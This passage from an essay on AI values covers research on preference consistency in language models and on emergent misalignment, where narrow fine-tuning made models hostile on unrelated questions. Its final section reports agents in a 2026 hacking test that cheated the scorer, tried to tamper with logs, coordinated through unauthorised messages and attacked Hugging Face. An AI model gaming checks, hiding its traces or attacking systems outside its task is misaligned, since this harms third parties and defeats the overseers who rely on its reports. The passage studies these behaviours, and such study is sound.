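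The models' choices were often inconsistent. On average, only 59.5 per cent of the series were consistent, meaning that a better version never did worse than a poorer one against the same alternative. The figures ranged from 10 to 80 per cent. When models compared two versions of a statement directly, they picked the better one 97 per cent of the time, so they could identify the better version but still failed to choose accordingly. The test is strict, since one small dip in seven steps counts as a failure, and most of the series rose overall. But larger models were not reliably more consistent. With reasoning off, the mid-sized version of GPT-5.4 scored 54 per cent and the full-sized version scored 41 per cent.

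Reasoning raised the smallest version in that family from 25 to 58 per cent, the middle one from 54 to 74 and the largest from 41 to 59. But it lowered one version of the Chinese model GLM-4.5 from 80 to 71. The gains were smallest on subjects such as religion and personal freedom, where people disagree and the models were already least consistent.

This is a little like Petersen's description of an agent reasoning its way to a better fit among its aims. A model with loose preferences has more room to revise them than a maximiser with an exact utility function. But a model could pass the test with any consistent preferences, including a preference for paperclips over people. Choices between sentences may also be poor evidence of what a model would do. *Utility Engineering* and *Incoherent Values?* both ask models to choose rather than to describe their values, and there is some reason to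 prefer this. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) reports that, on a measure of relative variation, rewording the instructions changed models' scores on a standard values questionnaire by 9.3 per cent but their choices in described situations by only 2.5 per cent.

### Narrow training with wide effects

A small amount of further training can change whatever values a model has. According to *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that training a model to write insecure code could make it give harmful or hostile answers to unrelated open questions about power, harm and society. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*. Others have since produced it in three families of models with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports. In some cases a single very small adjustment to the network was enough.

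These models could still refuse openly harmful requests, so they could still identify requests that people regard as harmful. The change was closer to one of motivation than of competence, as far as either word applies. This illustrates Dung's point that moral ability doesn't guarantee a motive to use it.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for ways to teach a model a narrow task without making it misbehave more broadly. They varied the learning schedule for one task and found no strong runs that learned it equally well while behaving better in general. The misbehavior varied across questions, and the model's internal activity before the narrow training partly predicted where it would appear. Perhaps earlier training had already linked careless code with other kinds of bad conduct, so strengthening one also strengthened the others.

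If so, moral traits in these models are linked. That helps when training improves them, but it also means that a model with a rich moral education may not keep its values through later training. A paperclip company that took a well-behaved language model and rewarded it only for paperclip production could not assume that the model would stay decent. But these experiments trained models on bad examples, which a reward for paperclips need not involve, so they don't show how much damage a reward unrelated to morality would do.

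### Agents that wanted the score

In July 2026, capable agents pursued a score outside an economic game. OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills when a large number of them attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Two members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI studying what the agents did and how they reasoned. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published the results as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

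In a summary, Greenblatt (2026) reports that the agents found a general way to cheat on the test within four hours. They then spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept the cheats, and tried to tamper with logs. About 1,200 agents coordinated through unauthorised messages. On this account, the agents were trying to get a better score and need not have had anything against the company they attacked.

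At least one agent noticed what another agent was probably doing, described it as malicious and declined to take part. This looks like a moral judgement that changed its behaviour, though it might equally have been a trained refusal. All the agents had learned from human writing that breaking into other people's systems is wrong, and this one applied that here while many others kept working on the score.

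The incident is weak evidence about what such agents ultimately want. The agents were taking a test of hacking, which may have made an attack seem like part of the job, and written reasoning is an imperfect guide to why a model acts. They may also have cared about the score as a means to something else. But they were capable enough to organise a project lasting several days, and as a group they still did not ask whether a higher score was worth attacking a company outside the test.
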